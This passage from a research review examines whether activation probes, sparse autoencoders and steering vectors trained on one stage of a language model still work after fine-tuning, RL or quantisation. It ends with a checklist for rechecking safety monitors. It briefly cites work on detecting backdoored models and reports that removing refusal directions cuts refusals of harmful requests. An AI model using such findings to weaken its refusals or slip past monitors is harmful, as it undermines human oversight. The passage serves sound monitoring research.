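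Duan calls the last of these a refusal monitor, but its labels record whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model refused it. It is essentially the probe that Tsatsos tested, and it survived well in both studies. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears, and a probe's survival on one set of prompts poorly predicts its survival on another. Where the activations were taken may also matter. Duan took them from the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of plain text, where chat training may affect them less.

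A probe can also become less useful in practice while its AUC barely changes. Across all updates, including quantisation, the harmfulness probe's median AUC fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Refitting probes on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases where Duan tried it. A cheaper repair needed no labels. It ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe $p$ to the result:

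$$\text{score}(x) = p\bigl(A\,h_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr).$$

A linear map fitted to matched pairs of prompts brought the personal-information probe back to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and it worked for the harmfulness probe too. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs failed. The information had evidently survived in a form a linear map could recover. Moving the probes' thresholds could not have restored the AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

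### Reinforcement learning and truthfulness

A probe can perform almost the same after RL simply because the model has hardly changed. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, activations after RL had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model, and the AUC of a harmfulness probe changed by at most 0.002.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, got a different result from a longer run, in which Olmo-3-7B was trained for 2,400 steps of RL on code. Their prompts paired names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked for one person's task. A probe trained on the base model identified the right task with an accuracy of 0.864 at the start and 0.714 at the end. Refitting the probe raised the final accuracy to 0.792, recovering only about half of the loss. The model's recall of the pairs also fell, from 0.59 to 0.51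 on a version with ten pairs, so RL may have damaged the information as well as moving it. However, this is a single training run, and they found no clear trend in the refitted probe in another measurement.

Probes for truth have kept their accuracy better after instruction tuning. Hongzhe Du and colleagues trained probes on the base model Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on true and false statements from six datasets. The probes averaged 89.5% accuracy on the base model and 93.2% on the Instruct model, where probes trained on Instruct itself averaged 92.7%. The prompts contained examples labelled TRUE or FALSE, and the probes used the last token before the model's answer. They may therefore detect which word the model is about to choose as well as whether it represents the statement as true.

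None of these studies tested a probe for deception. The nearest result that Tsatsos cites is from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who found that directions for detecting deliberately backdoored models worked across models with the same base but not across different bases. That study compared separate models rather than successive stages of training.

Probes can also keep working when training continues on the same objective. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will succeed at a task. It reports that a probe trained at step 200,000 of pretraining still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. A study of a new objective needs this kind of baseline, because probes might get somewhat worse even if the objective stays the same.

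### Sparse autoencoders on fine-tuned models

The first tests of whether SAEs still work after chat training were encouraging. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, replaced a middle layer's activations in Mistral-7B's chat version with an SAE's reconstruction of them. This raised the model's prediction loss from 1.70 to 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model, and to 1.80 with one trained on the base model. The two SAEs differed more in how much of the activations' variance they explained, which was 69% for the chat model's SAE and 61% for the base model's.

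These figures exclude activations with unusually large norms, which the transferred SAEs reconstructed badly. Such activations make up fewer than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed this, whereas training a new SAE took 800 million. The base SAE failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights differ from its base weights by an unusually large amount.

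In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six pairs of models, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Switching from web text to chat text raised the base SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from further training.

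Despite good reconstruction, the base and chat models activated different features on some tokens. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, and found that the sets of active features had a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5. Selecting tokens this way guarantees some difference in features, so the comparison needs a baseline from equally different activations within one model. Even so, a feature's label from the base model may not describe when the feature is active in the chat model.

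In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream, a masked diffusion model, and inserted both sets into the tuned version. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two sets performed almost identically on reconstruction and prediction loss. At layer 27, the last, the base SAE raised prediction loss much more than the SAE trained on the tuned version did when the model was following instructions. This fits the larger feature drift that Du and colleagues found near the output during RL. Their SAE's unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539 over the run, although the Jaccard index of the active features fell to 0.716. But they trained that SAE on activations from every checkpoint, so its nearly constant error is not evidence that a base SAE would transfer.

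The test by Wang and colleagues covers Dream's instruction tuning, not its earlier conversion from Qwen. Applying a Qwen SAE to Dream would test the larger change in objective. If Kong and colleagues are right that conversion builds new computation in the early layers, the SAE should fail in those layers too, not only at the last one.

### Steering vectors from another stage

Hongzhe Du and colleagues also measured how well the base model's truthfulness direction steers later versions of the model. They added the direction to activations to change an answer from FALSE to TRUE, or subtracted it to do the reverse, and recorded the change in probability as a fraction of the largest possible change. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model's direction averaged 0.78 over the six datasets, and the Instruct model's own direction averaged 0.76.

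The base model's refusal direction did not transfer in this way. The table shows how often Instruct refused requests after the same researchers added or removed refusal directions taken from three models.

| Source of direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Harmful requests refused after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |
| SFT model | 98% | 36% |
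| Instruct itself | 100% | 1% |

Adding the base direction to the base model had made it refuse 59% of harmless requests, so the direction did have an effect before post-training. Other developers trained the SFT model from the same base model as Instruct, so it is not an earlier stage of Instruct. Its direction still worked on Instruct, so the separate fine-tuning runs must have produced similar refusal directions. Adding that direction worked almost perfectly, but removing it worked only in part, as one would expect after a moderate rotation.

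Together, these results suggest that a probe can still detect a distinction after that distinction has stopped controlling the model's behaviour. For the same two Llama models, the harmfulness probe that Tsatsos trained on the base model worked slightly better on Instruct, but steering Instruct with the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect. Both the probe and the direction come from contrasts between harmful and harmless requests. The prompts and layers differed, so a proper test would use a single vector both to read and to steer the two models.

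The refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues is closer to such a test, since it used one SAE trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B. They built one refusal direction from the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts in the base model and another from the 64 that did so in the chat model. Only five features were in both sets. Removing the chat direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base direction cut it only to about 70%. The SAE could still describe the chat model, but features chosen by their activity in the base model had much less effect on refusal. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because they took the chat activations from a template token and the base activations from a line break.

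Steering vectors can also transfer backwards, from post-trained models to base models. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that vectors extracted from instructions in post-trained models made three base models perform the same tasks almost as well as the post-trained models did with those vectors. In the OLMo-2 family, these vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, but hardly changed with RL. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematics in related models gave base models 28% to 74% of the gain they got from vectors trained specifically for them. Like other steering results, these do not show that a base model produces such vectors itself when needed.

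### What to recheck after each training stage

The results support a few inexpensive checks whenever training changes a model's weights.

| Check on the new model | What to do if it fails | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the old probe on prompts from several sources | Refit the probe or realign the activations | Whether the model uses the information |
| Missed cases and false alarms at the old threshold | Recalibrate, if AUC is unchanged | Whether the threshold suits other prompts |
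| SAE error at each layer, including template tokens, and prediction loss with the SAE inserted | Train the SAE further | Whether features still have the same meaning |
| Effects of adding and removing the old steering vector, compared with a random vector | Extract a new vector | Whether other mechanisms also produce the behaviour |

Refitting is useful even when the old probe passes, because it shows how much more accurate a new probe would be. If the old probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, the information has moved. If both fail, the information may have disappeared, or it may remain in a form that a linear probe can't detect. These comparisons require a probe that already works on unfamiliar data in the original model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tests how well truth probes generalise in the unmodified model before applying them to fine-tuned versions.

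A successful probe also does not show that the model acts on what the probe detects. In one test by Ravulapalli and Chadha, a probe on Pythia-1.4B found the correct pairing in 95% of the trials that the model got wrong. Similarly, an SAE with low reconstruction error may still be poor at a practical task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than those for base models but were far worse at detecting AI-written text.

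Testing every probe at every layer can take a lot of compute, so Duan trained a predictor to rank them by risk, using only information available before the update. For kinds of update that the predictor had not seen, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. The rankings are accurate enough to help decide which probes to test first, but not to replace the tests.

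All four checks are needed after SFT or LoRA, since both have moved directions and thresholds. After RL, comparing activations on a fixed set of prompts shows whether the model has changed enough for the other checks to be informative. Conversion to masked prediction needs the most caution, because a model without Dream's one-place offset predicts from a different position than the original model did, so an old probe may read the wrong position.
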